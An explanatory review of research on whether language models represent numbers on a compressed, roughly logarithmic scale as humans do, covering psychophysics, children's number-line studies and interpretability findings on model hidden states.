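# Do Language Models Compress Magnitudes the Way Humans Do?

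## How people compress magnitudes, and what a test on a language model can show

A magnitude is anything that comes in amounts, such as a weight, a duration, a count of dots or a probability. People judge magnitudes more by ratios than by differences, so going from 10 to 20 seems about as large a step as going from 100 to 200. Psychologists call this logarithmic compression, because a logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal space and so squeezes large values together.

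People also pull their estimates toward the middle of the range they have seen, shift them toward a number they have just been shown, and tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up any or none of these patterns.

On present evidence, magnitudes are compressed inside the language models that researchers have examined, but only some of those models show the human behaviour that goes with compression. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) examined small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. In every model, the distance between the internal states for two numbers followed the ratio between those numbers, but the models differed in how well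 they could tell two quantities apart. Testing whether the numbers a model states are too high or too low requires separate experiments.

### From Weber's law to a logarithmic scale

In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest change a person can notice is a roughly constant fraction of what was there before. If S is the starting magnitude and ΔS the smallest noticeable change, then

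ΔS / S = k,

and k is the Weber fraction. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) gives the example of a person who lifts a 5 kg weight and needs another 0.1 kg to notice a difference. The Weber fraction is then 0.1/5 = 0.02. With a 10 kg weight the same person would need 0.2 kg.

The law also holds for number. According to Barner (2025), in *Numerical Cognition*, people who see two groups of objects too briefly to count them find it exactly as hard to tell 50 from 30 as 100 from 60. Infants can tell apart groups in a 1:2 ratio but struggle with 2:3, and by high school people can manage 7:8, a relative difference of about 14%. Written digits show some of the same effect. Moyer and Landauer found in 1967, as Cacioli recounts, that people take longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits are close in value.

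Weber's law is an approximation. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found that the law holds on average but that individual studies deviate widely from it in both directions. In a few studies, animals found discrimination easier at higher magnitudes. So a modest deviation from the law doesn't by itself show that a language model differs from animals.

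So far this concerns only differences at the edge of what people notice. Gustav Fechner turned it into a claim about the whole scale by treating every just noticeable step as an equal step of sensation. If sensation M grows by the same amount each time S grows by the same fraction, then dM = c · dS/S, and adding up the steps gives

M = c · ln(S / S₀),

where S₀ is the faintest stimulus that a person can detect. *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018) puts the principle this way: an arithmetic series of sensations corresponds to a geometric series of intensities. Take the weights again. With a Weber fraction of 0.02, the noticeable steps up from 5 kg are 5.1, 5.202, 5.306 and so on, and it takes 35 of them to reach 10 kg. From 10 kg to 20 kg it takes another 35.

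The weak point in Fechner's argument is his assumption that all just noticeable steps feel equally large, which Weber's measurements don't imply. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) notes that the logarithm has no special status in Dzhafarov and Colonius's more general theory of how to build mental scales from local discriminability.

Stanley Smith Stevens tried to do without the assumption. He asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly, and as *On the difficulty to think in ratios* recounts, he found a power law where Fechner had expected a logarithm:

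M = a · S^b.

The exponent b, the Stevens exponent, measures the compression. At b = 1 the scale is linear, below 1 it compresses, above 1 it expands. The human values that Cacioli cites run from about 0.33 for brightness to about 3.5 for electric shock. As b approaches 0, the power law becomes hard to tell from a logarithm, which is easiest to see from where 10 and 100 fall on a scale that runs from 1 to 1,000:

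| Scale | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, b = 1 | 1% of the way | 10% of the way |
| Cube root, b = 1/3 | 13% | 40% |
| b = 0.01 | 33% | 66% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 67% |

### Where people put numbers on a line

Much of the evidence on how people space numbers comes from one task, in which the experimenter shows a line with a number at each end and asks where another number belongs.

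Siegler and Opfer (2003), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, gave this task to second, fourth and sixth graders and to adults, with lines from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 1,000. On the longer line, the second graders' marks followed a logarithmic curve and the sixth graders' a straight line, while the fourth graders split about evenly between the two. The same second graders whose marks were logarithmic on the longer line came much closer to a straight line on the shorter one. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Early Development of Estimation Skills*, a young child puts 15 about where 60 belongs on a line from 0 to 100. A purely logarithmic scale would put it in almost the same place, since ln 15 / ln 100 = 0.59.

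This compression can also disappear quickly. Logarithmic and linear scales from 1 to 1,000 differ most at 150, which the logarithmic scale places where 725 belongs. Opfer and Siegler (2005), in *Microgenetic Changes in Representations of Numerical Magnitude*, studied 61 second graders who spaced numbers logarithmically on a number line, and corrected some of them on a single number. After one correction at 150, a straight line became the better fit for 85% of the children in that group, up from none. Corrections at 5 or 725 produced the same change in 33% and 40% of children, respectively, and children who got no correction did not change.

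Western children grow up with rulers and page numbers, so these results don't show what people do without them. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) gave the task to 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. The participants saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right, and pointed to where other quantities belonged. These quantities were sets of dots, sequences of tones, or spoken words in Mundurucu or Portuguese. The participants had two practice trials, both with the end points, and received no feedback. They placed the quantities in order but compressed them, putting 3 or 4 at the middle of the line. (The middle of a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 is 3.2.) American adults spaced numerals and small, countable sets of dots evenly, but their answers also had a logarithmic component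 for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots.

The Mundurucu with the most schooling placed Portuguese number words on a linear scale, but Mundurucu number words and dots on a compressed one. How people place a number therefore depends on its format as well as its size, so a test on written digits needs a different human baseline from a test on dots.

It is less certain that all human groups start out placing numbers logarithmically. *More linear than log?* reports that preschool studies with dots disagree with one another. Adults among the Yupno, another indigenous people, placed numbers only at the two ends of the line.

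### Two other readings of the same marks

People with a linear mental scale could still place numbers on a line in a logarithmic pattern. Cantlon and colleagues argued in 2009 that the Mundurucu might have a linear sense of number with scalar variability, which means that the spread of repeated estimates grows in proportion to the quantity. Someone whose estimates of 10 dots typically miss by 2 would then typically miss by 20 on 100 dots. Estimates of neighbouring large numbers therefore overlap, and the amount of overlap depends on the ratio between the numbers, consistent with Weber's law. If people place a number by how similar it seems to each end of the line, and similarity depends on this overlap, their placements will form a curve.

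Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, acknowledge that a logarithmic scale with constant spread and a linear scale with proportional spread fit behaviour equally well in plain discrimination. Dehaene's group nevertheless kept the logarithmic account, for reasons it gave in a reply to Cantlon, *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (2009). The group argued that the similarity account requires people to make fine distinctions in similarity even between numbers that nobody would confuse, and does not easily explain why one person's answers fall on a straight line for Portuguese number words and on a curve for Mundurucu ones. The reply also proposes testing whether errors form a symmetric bell curve on a logarithmic axis, as the logarithmic account predicts. Recordings from neurons and brain imaging had so far supported that prediction.

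Kanayet and Opfer (2009), in *Why Children's Number-line Estimates Follow Fechner's Law*, used unfamiliar number lines to try to distinguish logarithmic compression from a linear scale with scalar variability. If large numbers blur together, as the second account holds, second graders should bunch their marks around the middle of a line from 900 to 1,000. They did not, and the logarithmic prediction missed by 8 units on average, compared with 23 for the linear one. This is stronger evidence against blurring than for compression, because a logarithmic curve is almost straight between 900 and 1,000. On a line from 900 to 1,900, the logarithmic prediction's advantage was too small to mean much, and the group of children was small.

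The other objection starts from the line itself. It has two ends, so placing 43 between 0 and 100 means judging what share 43 is of 100. Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental change in numerical estimation*, put Stevens's power law to work on that judgement. If people perceive both the part and the remainder with exponent b, the mark for a true share x falls at

y = x^b / (x^b + (1 − x)^b).

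With b = 0.5, the proportion formula places 10 at 25, 50 at 50, and 90 at 75. A pure logarithm would place 90 at 98. Both curves place small numbers too far to the right, by different amounts. Above the midpoint, the logarithm still places numbers too far to the right, but the proportion formula places them too far to the left. Slusser and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had tested many small numbers and very few large ones. In their own data, from children aged 5 to 10, the proportion formula fitted better at every age. On this view, b gradually approaches 1 as children grow up, and they start to use the midpoint as a further landmark, without switching from one scale to another.

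Adults show the same waves of over- and underestimation, but smaller. Patalano, Kayton and Barth (2023), in *Modeling the left digit effect in adult number line estimation*, had 60 adults place every number from 0 to 100 on a line and found an average error of just under 4% of the line's length. They also found that people place numbers such as 39 and 41 too far apart, as if the change in first digit made the difference larger. This effect comes from the written form of a number, not its size, so it may also matter when testing a language model, which reads digits.

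The dispute is still open. Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024), in *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, reviewed the variants of the task and sided with the shift from logarithmic to linear. Kim and Opfer, in *Numerical and Non-numerical Magnitude Estimation*, report that a mix of the two scales predicts estimates better than the proportion formulas do, for numbers and for other quantities. The dispute is harder to settle because Opfer is an author of most of the studies cited here on the logarithmic-to-linear side, and Barth of most on the other. Both camps accept that the range on the line shapes the answers. Telling a language model that the answer lies between 0 and 100 changes the task in the same way.

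### Why a logarithmic scale might be worth having

The theory of efficient coding explains compression as a way to allocate limited precision. If a system has only 30 levels to distinguish the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and spaces them evenly, 27 of them go to numbers above 100, which is wasteful if small numbers are far more common. If the frequency of each number n is proportional to 1/n, the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each account for about a third of all occurrences. A system that allocates levels in proportion to use then gives ten to each range. The scale is logarithmic because equal ratios get equal numbers of levels. Dehaene and colleagues suggested something similar for the brain, where a logarithmic code, like a slide rule, would cover several orders of magnitude compactly and with the same relative precision throughout.

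The argument depends on how often numbers occur. Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages like those used to train language models. Frequency fell off as n^(−0.77), so a number ten times larger appeared about a sixth as often, rather than a tenth as often, as it would with the ideal exponent of −1. According to *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, a logarithmic scale follows only if the exponent is exactly −1, but Cacioli relies on a version of the theory that yields roughly logarithmic scales for exponents from −0.5 to −1.5. In the simple allotment above, an exponent of −0.77 would lead to a power law with b = 0.23, which compresses strongly but less than a logarithm.

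Brains have another reason to compress magnitudes, because neurons use energy and can fire only so fast. A language model doesn't have these biological limits. If it still spaces numbers logarithmically, the statistics of text may be enough to produce that scale. Cacioli's evidence for this is correlational. A direct test would train models on text with a different mix of numbers, which the study did not do.

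### Why compression alone does not bias an estimate

A mind or machine can store quantities on a logarithmic scale without underestimating large ones, as long as the conversion back undoes the compression. For example, if it stores 200 as its natural logarithm, 5.30, taking the exponential gives 200 again.

Noise alone biases the estimates very little. If the stored value varies around 5.30, the natural log of 200, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates are typically off by about 20%. Half still fall above 200 and half below, but their average is about 2% too high because upward errors are larger in absolute terms than downward ones.

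Combine the noise with an expectation and a real bias appears. Let the quantities in an experiment cluster around 100, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, so that about two thirds of them lie between 67 and 149. A person who has learned this range and gets a noisy impression of the next quantity does best to compromise between the two. The best weight for the impression is

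w = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8,

which leaves 0.2 for the middle of the range. The typical estimate for a true value T is then 100 · (T/100)^0.8. A true 50 yields 57, a true 100 yields 100, and a true 200 yields 174. If the noise doubles, w falls to 0.5, and the estimates for 50 and 200 become 71 and 141.

This is regression toward the middle, where estimates of small values are too high and estimates of large ones are too low. Psychologists, who also call it central tendency, have long known the pattern from experiments in which people reproduce lengths or durations drawn from a fixed range. It is not a sign of poor judgement, because someone who ignored the range would avoid the bias but make larger errors overall.

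Regression toward the middle is not evidence of a logarithmic code, because the same compromise on a linear scale also produces it. The pattern can have other causes too. *The Development of Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Number Line Estimations* explains that people who judge positions on a number line by its two end points overestimate numbers below the midpoint and underestimate those above it. The proportion formula produces this pattern without any learned expectation.

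The other source of bias is a faulty conversion from the mental scale to the response. A child who takes a number's position on a logarithmic scale and marks the same position on a straight line will put 150 where 725 belongs, even without noise. A single correction can remove this error, which Opfer and Siegler interpreted as a switch from one mental scale to another. The result is equally consistent with the child keeping the same sense of number and learning, within minutes, a better way to turn it into a mark on paper. The distinction matters in practice for language models, because a different instruction or a few worked examples could change a model's stated estimates without changing its internal scale.

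### How a number enters a language model, and three levels of test

Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Cacioli used 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Meta's Llama-3-8B handles 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral-7B splits all 26 into separate digits. Each model turns every token into a list of 4,096 numbers, then revises the list in 32 steps called layers. The list after a given layer is called the hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it generates its answer this way, one token at a time.

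A language model receives a numeral exactly, whereas a person shown a group of dots may have to estimate their number from a glimpse. The same text run twice also gives the same hidden states. Any imprecision must come from the way the surrounding words change the hidden state, from a lack of information about the quantity, or from random sampling of the next token.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) tests how the surrounding words affect a model's representation of a number. It places each of the 26 numbers in five different sentences and measures how much the number's hidden state varies between them. Scalar variability predicts that this spread grows in proportion to the number, with an exponent of 1. The exponent was below zero in all three models and in each of the 16 layers studied. Along the direction in the hidden states that tracks magnitude, it was between −0.09 and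 −0.21, so the spread shrank as numbers grew. The likely reason is that small numbers appear in many kinds of sentence and large ones in few; how common a number was in web text closely predicted its spread. Five sentences give only a rough estimate, and variation between sentences is not the same as noise between repeated trials. Still, a linear scale with scalar variability, which behaviour could not rule out for people, does not describe these models' internal representations.

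Experiments can test how models represent magnitudes at three levels. In a test of internal spacing, researchers take the model's hidden states for many numbers, compute the distance between every pair, and check whether those distances follow the differences between the numbers or their ratios. In a discrimination test, the model judges which of two quantities is larger, and researchers vary the ratio to find the Weber fraction. This test has to use phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", because a model can compare 47 with 83 digit by digit without using a sense of size. In a test of stated estimates, the model estimates quantities across a range, and researchers compare its answers with the true values.

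A result at one level, such as a model's hidden states, does not establish what happens at another, such as its answers. Cacioli found that Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both space durations and distances logarithmically, yet did no better than chance at picking the longer of two durations or distances. The pairs mixed units, such as days and years, so trouble with conversion may account for part of that. Nor does discrimination by ratio establish a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale with growing spread fits it equally well. *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers* explains how people with a compressed sense of number can still give nearly linear answers when the task sets a quantity against two fixed end points. Conversely, a model that overestimates the lengths of short rivers and underestimates those of long ones may be unsure of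 the lengths, however its hidden states are spaced.

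## The spacing of numbers inside a model

A year before Cacioli measured distances between hidden states, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a literal number line in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They projected the hidden states for numbers of very different sizes onto one straight line and measured the gaps between them. They concluded that models compress large numbers, much as the human mental number line does. Their data do show compression, but its strength depends on the line chosen, and some of it may come from the length of the written number rather than its size.

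### Drawing the line and measuring the gaps

The researchers tested numbers in groups of 40 around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020, except for the lowest group, which ran from 1 to 20. To get the model to copy each number, they gave it three examples of a number equated with itself, such as "85=85", and then the number under study followed by an equals sign. They recorded the hidden state at that last equals sign, just before the model repeated the number, and dropped every number that the model failed to repeat.

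A hidden state has a thousand or more dimensions, so reducing it to a position on a line requires choosing a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states spread out most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which position varies most closely with those values. For each method, the researchers reported the layer where the line captured the most.

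They then averaged the positions within each group and looked at the steps from one group to the next. Their scaling index β is the factor by which each step exceeds the one before it:

step i = α · β^i,

where α only sets the overall length. If β = 1, every power of ten takes up the same stretch of line, which makes the scale logarithmic. On a linear scale the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100, so β = 10. Between these values, the steps add up to a position that grows as β^i, and because the i-th group lies at N = 10^i,

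β^i = 10^(i · log₁₀ β) = N^(log₁₀ β).

This is Stevens's power law with exponent b = log₁₀ β. For example, a β of 2 gives b = 0.30, which is close to the human exponent for brightness.

When β is below 1, each step is smaller than the last and the line approaches a limit. This is stronger compression than any logarithm produces. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, has a β of 0.54 under PCA, so all its steps above 100, however many there are, add up to at most 1.2 times the step from 10 to 100.

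| Model | β, PCA | Exponent b | β, PLS | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | −0.27 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | −0.24 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | −0.08 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.02 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

On the PCA lines, all six models space numbers roughly logarithmically or compress them more. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher PCA values as approaching linear spacing, but even 1.33 is far from the 10 that linear spacing would give. It converts to an exponent of 0.12, which means heavier compression than Stevens found for brightness.

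### Why PCA and PLS disagree

The PLS lines look quite different. Pythia's changes from a line with a ceiling to a mild power law, and Mistral's from almost exactly logarithmic to linear or beyond. Mistral's value of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28, so we can conclude little more than that it is large.

AlQuabeh and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to PLS, which was fitted to predict the raw number. When one group lies near 10 and another near 10,000, predicting raw values mostly means getting the largest group right, so PLS tends to find a direction that sets that group far apart from the rest. This produces a high β more or less by construction.

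But PCA can also misrepresent the spacing, because it picks out the direction of greatest spread, whatever causes that spread. In these models, that direction accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variation between hidden states. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) also found that linear functions recovered numbers very well in models from several major providers (an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect), even though the principal components explained less than 40% of the variation. The directions that carry a number's value need not be the ones along which the states differ most.

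The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect order and 0 for none, to check whether a line kept the numbers in order. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.41 on the PCA line, so its β of 1.14 describes the spacing of positions that are largely out of order. It scored 0.93 on the PLS line, from a slightly later layer, so the model encoded the order of the numbers, but not along its direction of greatest spread.

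Measuring spacing along a straight line can also mislead, because it can make evenly spaced points on a curve look compressed. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along curves. If four quantities sit at equal intervals around a quarter circle of radius 1, their heights are 0, 0.50, 0.87 and 1, so the steps between them shrink from 0.50 to 0.37 to 0.13.

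So the spacing of numbers found in a model depends on the method, and no single spacing is the true one. The PCA result is best read as describing the largest differences between hidden states, and the PLS result as describing what a linear readout for raw values could extract.

### Size or length

Larger numbers also have more digits, and the groups in this study make size and length hard to separate. Each group around a power of ten has 19 numbers below that power and 21 at or above it, so the average length is about half a digit more than that of the group's shorter numbers, and it grows by one digit from each group to the next. A model that encoded only the number of digits would produce equal steps between groups and a β of about 1, the value for perfectly logarithmic spacing.

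The rank correlations don't rule this out, even though they exceed 0.9 on the PCA line in five of the six models. If the five groups were in order along the line but the numbers within each group were shuffled, the correlation would still be about 0.96.

AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for the effect of length by running the same procedure on random letter strings of matching length. The letter strings showed almost no order in GPT-2 Large (0.11, against 0.95 for numbers) and not much in LLaMA-2-7B (0.45 against 0.97). The results from these two models are the study's best evidence that the line reflects more than length. In Pythia, however, the letter strings were nearly as well ordered as the numbers (0.89 against 0.94) and had almost the same β (0.53 against 0.54). In Mistral, they also scored 0.89 and were more strongly compressed than the numbers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they were better ordered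 than the numbers.

The choice of layers adds to the doubt. The PCA lines for LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral came from layer 3, and the one for LLaMA-3.1-8B came from layer 1. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) found that estimates of a number's value from the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B fell into flat bands, one for each number of digits. Differences between numbers with the same number of digits appeared only in later layers.

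Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and found wider gaps than a logarithm predicts where numbers gain a digit, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. For numbers from 70 to 130, logarithmic distance alone reached a correlation of at most 0.44 with the distances inside Llama-3-8B. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of 100 raised that to 0.68. The same kind of addition made little difference around 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. Llama-3-8B turns both 99 and 100 into single tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain the wider gap between them in that model.

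That range, 70 to 130, covers all of AlQuabeh and colleagues' group around 100. Digit count matters less over a wider range. Cacioli's Weber's-law study included many numbers of equal length, such as 20, 30 and 40. He attributed 55% to 63% of the variation in distances to logarithmic size and 8% to 15% to digit count. Logarithmic compression in these models is therefore probably real, but groups centred on powers of ten are about the worst groups to measure it in.

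The number-line study also tested two Llama models on real quantities, asking for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places. The researchers kept the correct answers and applied PLS to the hidden state at the question mark. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, birth years formed a well-ordered line (0.84) with a β of 0.50, which the researchers interpreted as high compression. In the 1-billion-parameter model, birth years showed no order (0.03). Populations were only moderately ordered in both models.

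However, β doesn't mean the same thing for birth years as it did before. The researchers divided the answers into four equally sized groups, so successive groups no longer differ by a factor of ten. If each group holds the same number of people and most of the celebrities are recent, the later groups cover fewer years, and even a linear scale would give a β below 1.

### Linear, digit-wise and wave-like codes

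Other researchers have studied the same kinds of hidden states and described something other than a compressed line. Most used probes, which are simple functions trained to estimate a number from a hidden state.

Zhu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained their probes to predict log₂ of each number, because raw values over such a range made the regression unstable. Linear probes recovered the logarithms with high correlations, and more flexible probes were not clearly better. This result is consistent with a logarithmic number line but doesn't prove one, since there was no comparable probe for raw values. The paper's title nevertheless suggests a linear number line, and Cacioli presents the paper as a rival to the logarithmic account.

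*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) supports that reading. The paper's linear probes for log₂ in Mistral-7B were typically off by 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The error on the artificial prompts was smaller partly because their format was narrow. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on numbers in scientific notation, and vice versa.

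An error of 2% is too large for arithmetic, because a model that represented 833 only to within 2% could not distinguish it from 820. In Zhu and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the probes' estimates were within 1% of the true number.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, it was usually off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a correct answer of 833, errors such as 823 or 633 were more likely than 834. If the model had only an approximate sense of size, 834 would be the more likely error because it is closer to the correct answer.

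Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. It places the digit t on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with ten hours:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

For numbers up to 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. A probe that put the whole number on one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers also edited the hidden state of a number to move one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Similar edits along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

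In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted waves to whole numbers instead of circles to digits. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, and one with a period of 100 has the same value at 7, 107 and 207. Enough waves with different periods identify a number exactly, as the hands of a clock identify a time. A probe built on this idea recovered the integers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the input embeddings, the lists of values a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The probe also worked on numbers left out of its training, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

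Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B showed little sign of waves, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition doesn't require the wave pattern. In most of the others, the pattern persists beyond the input. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) decoded the numbers in ordinary sentences, on subjects such as cooking and medicine, from most layers of six models with over 90% accuracy.

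### Which accounts can be true together

A hidden state can encode a number in several ways at once. For example, it could contain only the number's logarithm and its last digit, with the ten digits arranged in a circle. Then 47 and 57 would share a point on the circle and differ only in their logarithms, while 47 and 42 would be closer in size but on opposite sides of the circle. Among numbers this similar, positions on the circle can easily determine which pairs are far apart in the hidden state. Between 1 and 1,000, the logarithm changes far more but the circle stays the same size, so the overall pattern of distances can look logarithmic.

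A single internal state could encode both a number's logarithm, which a linear probe would find, and a digit, which a circular probe would find. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found an arrangement of this kind in three mid-sized models, a helix, which circles an axis while advancing along it. Changing the helix changed the models' answers to addition and subtraction problems. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) similarly reports separate linear directions for a number's size and for whether it is odd or even.

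Zhu and colleagues' own experiments contain evidence for both kinds of code, one for individual digits and one for overall size. When Mistral was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the digit 5 with one from the digit 9. The model answered 10912, the correct sum of 9678 and 1234. Replacing the state at the 7 changed only the tens, even though a probe at that position could read the value of all the digits up to that point. But pushing the hidden states in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for magnitude made the answer larger 73% of the time.

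The digit-wise and wave-like accounts are similar and hard to tell apart. A circle for the tens digit puts 71 and 79 at the same point, while a wave with a period of 100 puts them slightly apart. Both accounts explain how a model can be exact, which a compressed line cannot explain, but neither explains how the model represents rough size.

Some stronger claims do conflict. Numbers along the main direction of spread can't be both evenly and logarithmically spaced over a wide range, although the two spacings are nearly the same over a short one. Digits also can't be the only code if a single direction gives a number's approximate size. Levy and Geva call the digit code an alternative to a code for value, but they acknowledge that a model might hold several redundant codes. Kadlčík and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the matter, because they counted a probe as right only if it gave the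 exact integer. A logarithmic probe with a 2% error would have failed on most numbers above about 25.

A visible wave also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of language model, developed a stronger wave with period 10 than a transformer, the type used in today's chatbots. But the probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

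### Number frequencies as an explanation

If models compress numbers because small ones are more common in text, as efficient coding holds, then models trained on a different mix of numbers should space them differently. In 2026, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, tested this on existing models. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four pretraining corpora, the collections of text that a model first learns from, and fitted

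count(N) ∝ N^α.

This α is unrelated to the α in the formula for steps. A more negative value means that frequency falls faster as numbers get larger. The researchers then used PCA to estimate β for nine base models, which had received no instruction tuning. β was larger, meaning less compression, where frequencies fell more slowly. Models with less compressed lines also compared numbers more accurately.

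Efficient coding predicts this pattern, and the causation can't be reversed, because the spacing inside a model can't affect text its developers had already collected. But the nine models share four corpora, so they aren't nine independent tests. Four corpora can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the order of the frequencies and the order of the compression would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

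A corpus with many large integers may also contain more code, tables or mathematics, and any of these could change how a model represents numbers. Models trained on the same corpus often also share a tokenizer and a design.

GPT-2's PCA line seems more compressed than the number frequencies in its training text would predict. If the space each number takes up in a model is proportional to its frequency, b is 1 + α, and the exponent of 0.23 that follows from Cacioli's count of OpenWebText corresponds to a β of 1.7. OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, but GPT-2's β was 0.58, which would require an α of −1.24. Cacioli counted only up to 1,000, and a steeper decline among larger numbers would narrow the gap. Still, the gap suggests that something besides frequency, perhaps length, contributes to the compression.

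Comparing numbers within one model, as Cacioli did for the spread between sentences, has another problem. Common numbers are mostly small, so frequency and size predict nearly the same thing. Pairs such as 97 and 100, where the larger number is more common, would be more informative. Frequency also correlates with the form of a model's representations outside arithmetic. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often terms appear in training text and whether a model encodes facts about them linearly.

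Fu and colleagues tested directly what causes the waves by changing the training text. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, and in one version replaced every number with a random draw from all the numbers in the corpus. Each number stayed as common as before but lost its connection to the words around it. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 survived, so how often each number appears is enough to produce them. A linear probe's accuracy at recovering the last digit fell to chance, so that accuracy depends on the context in which numbers appear.

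Fu and colleagues did not measure compression, but the same experiment could test its cause. If logarithmic spacing remained after the random replacement, frequencies would be enough to cause it. If it disappeared, the models must be learning it from how numbers are used, for instance from 40 and 50 appearing in similar sentences. A second experiment could keep the sentences natural but make large numbers more common, to test whether β rises as the four corpora suggest.

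## How similar models say two numbers are

Measuring distances between hidden states requires access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't provide. A simpler approach is to ask the model how similar two numbers are. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. The ratings mostly followed the ratio between the two numbers, as human judgements of size do, but they were also higher when the numbers shared digits.

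The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. The prompt asked only for a rating from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). Each model rated a million ordered pairs, always giving its most likely answer, and the researchers averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair. When they repeated the experiment with some randomness in the answers, the correlation between the new and original ratings ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral to 0.96 for Claude.

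### Similar in size or similar in writing

The researchers tried to predict the ratings from two measures of distance. For numbers x and y, their logarithmic distance is

d = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|).

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so d is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The predicted similarity is therefore that ratio. It is 0.50 for 10 and 20 but 0.98 for 500 and 510, although both pairs differ by 10. A tiny added constant makes the formula work for 0.

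The other measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one written number into the other. It does not depend on the numbers' size. For numbers of up to three digits, the distance is at most 3, and the researchers rescaled it so that three edits give a similarity of 0 and no edits give 1.

The two measures give opposite results for whether 200 is more similar to 199 or 900. By size, 200 is far closer to 199, with a ratio of 0.995 compared with 0.22 for 900. By digits, it is closer to 900, because turning 200 into 900 means replacing only one digit, for a similarity of 0.67, while turning it into 199 means replacing all three, for a similarity of 0.

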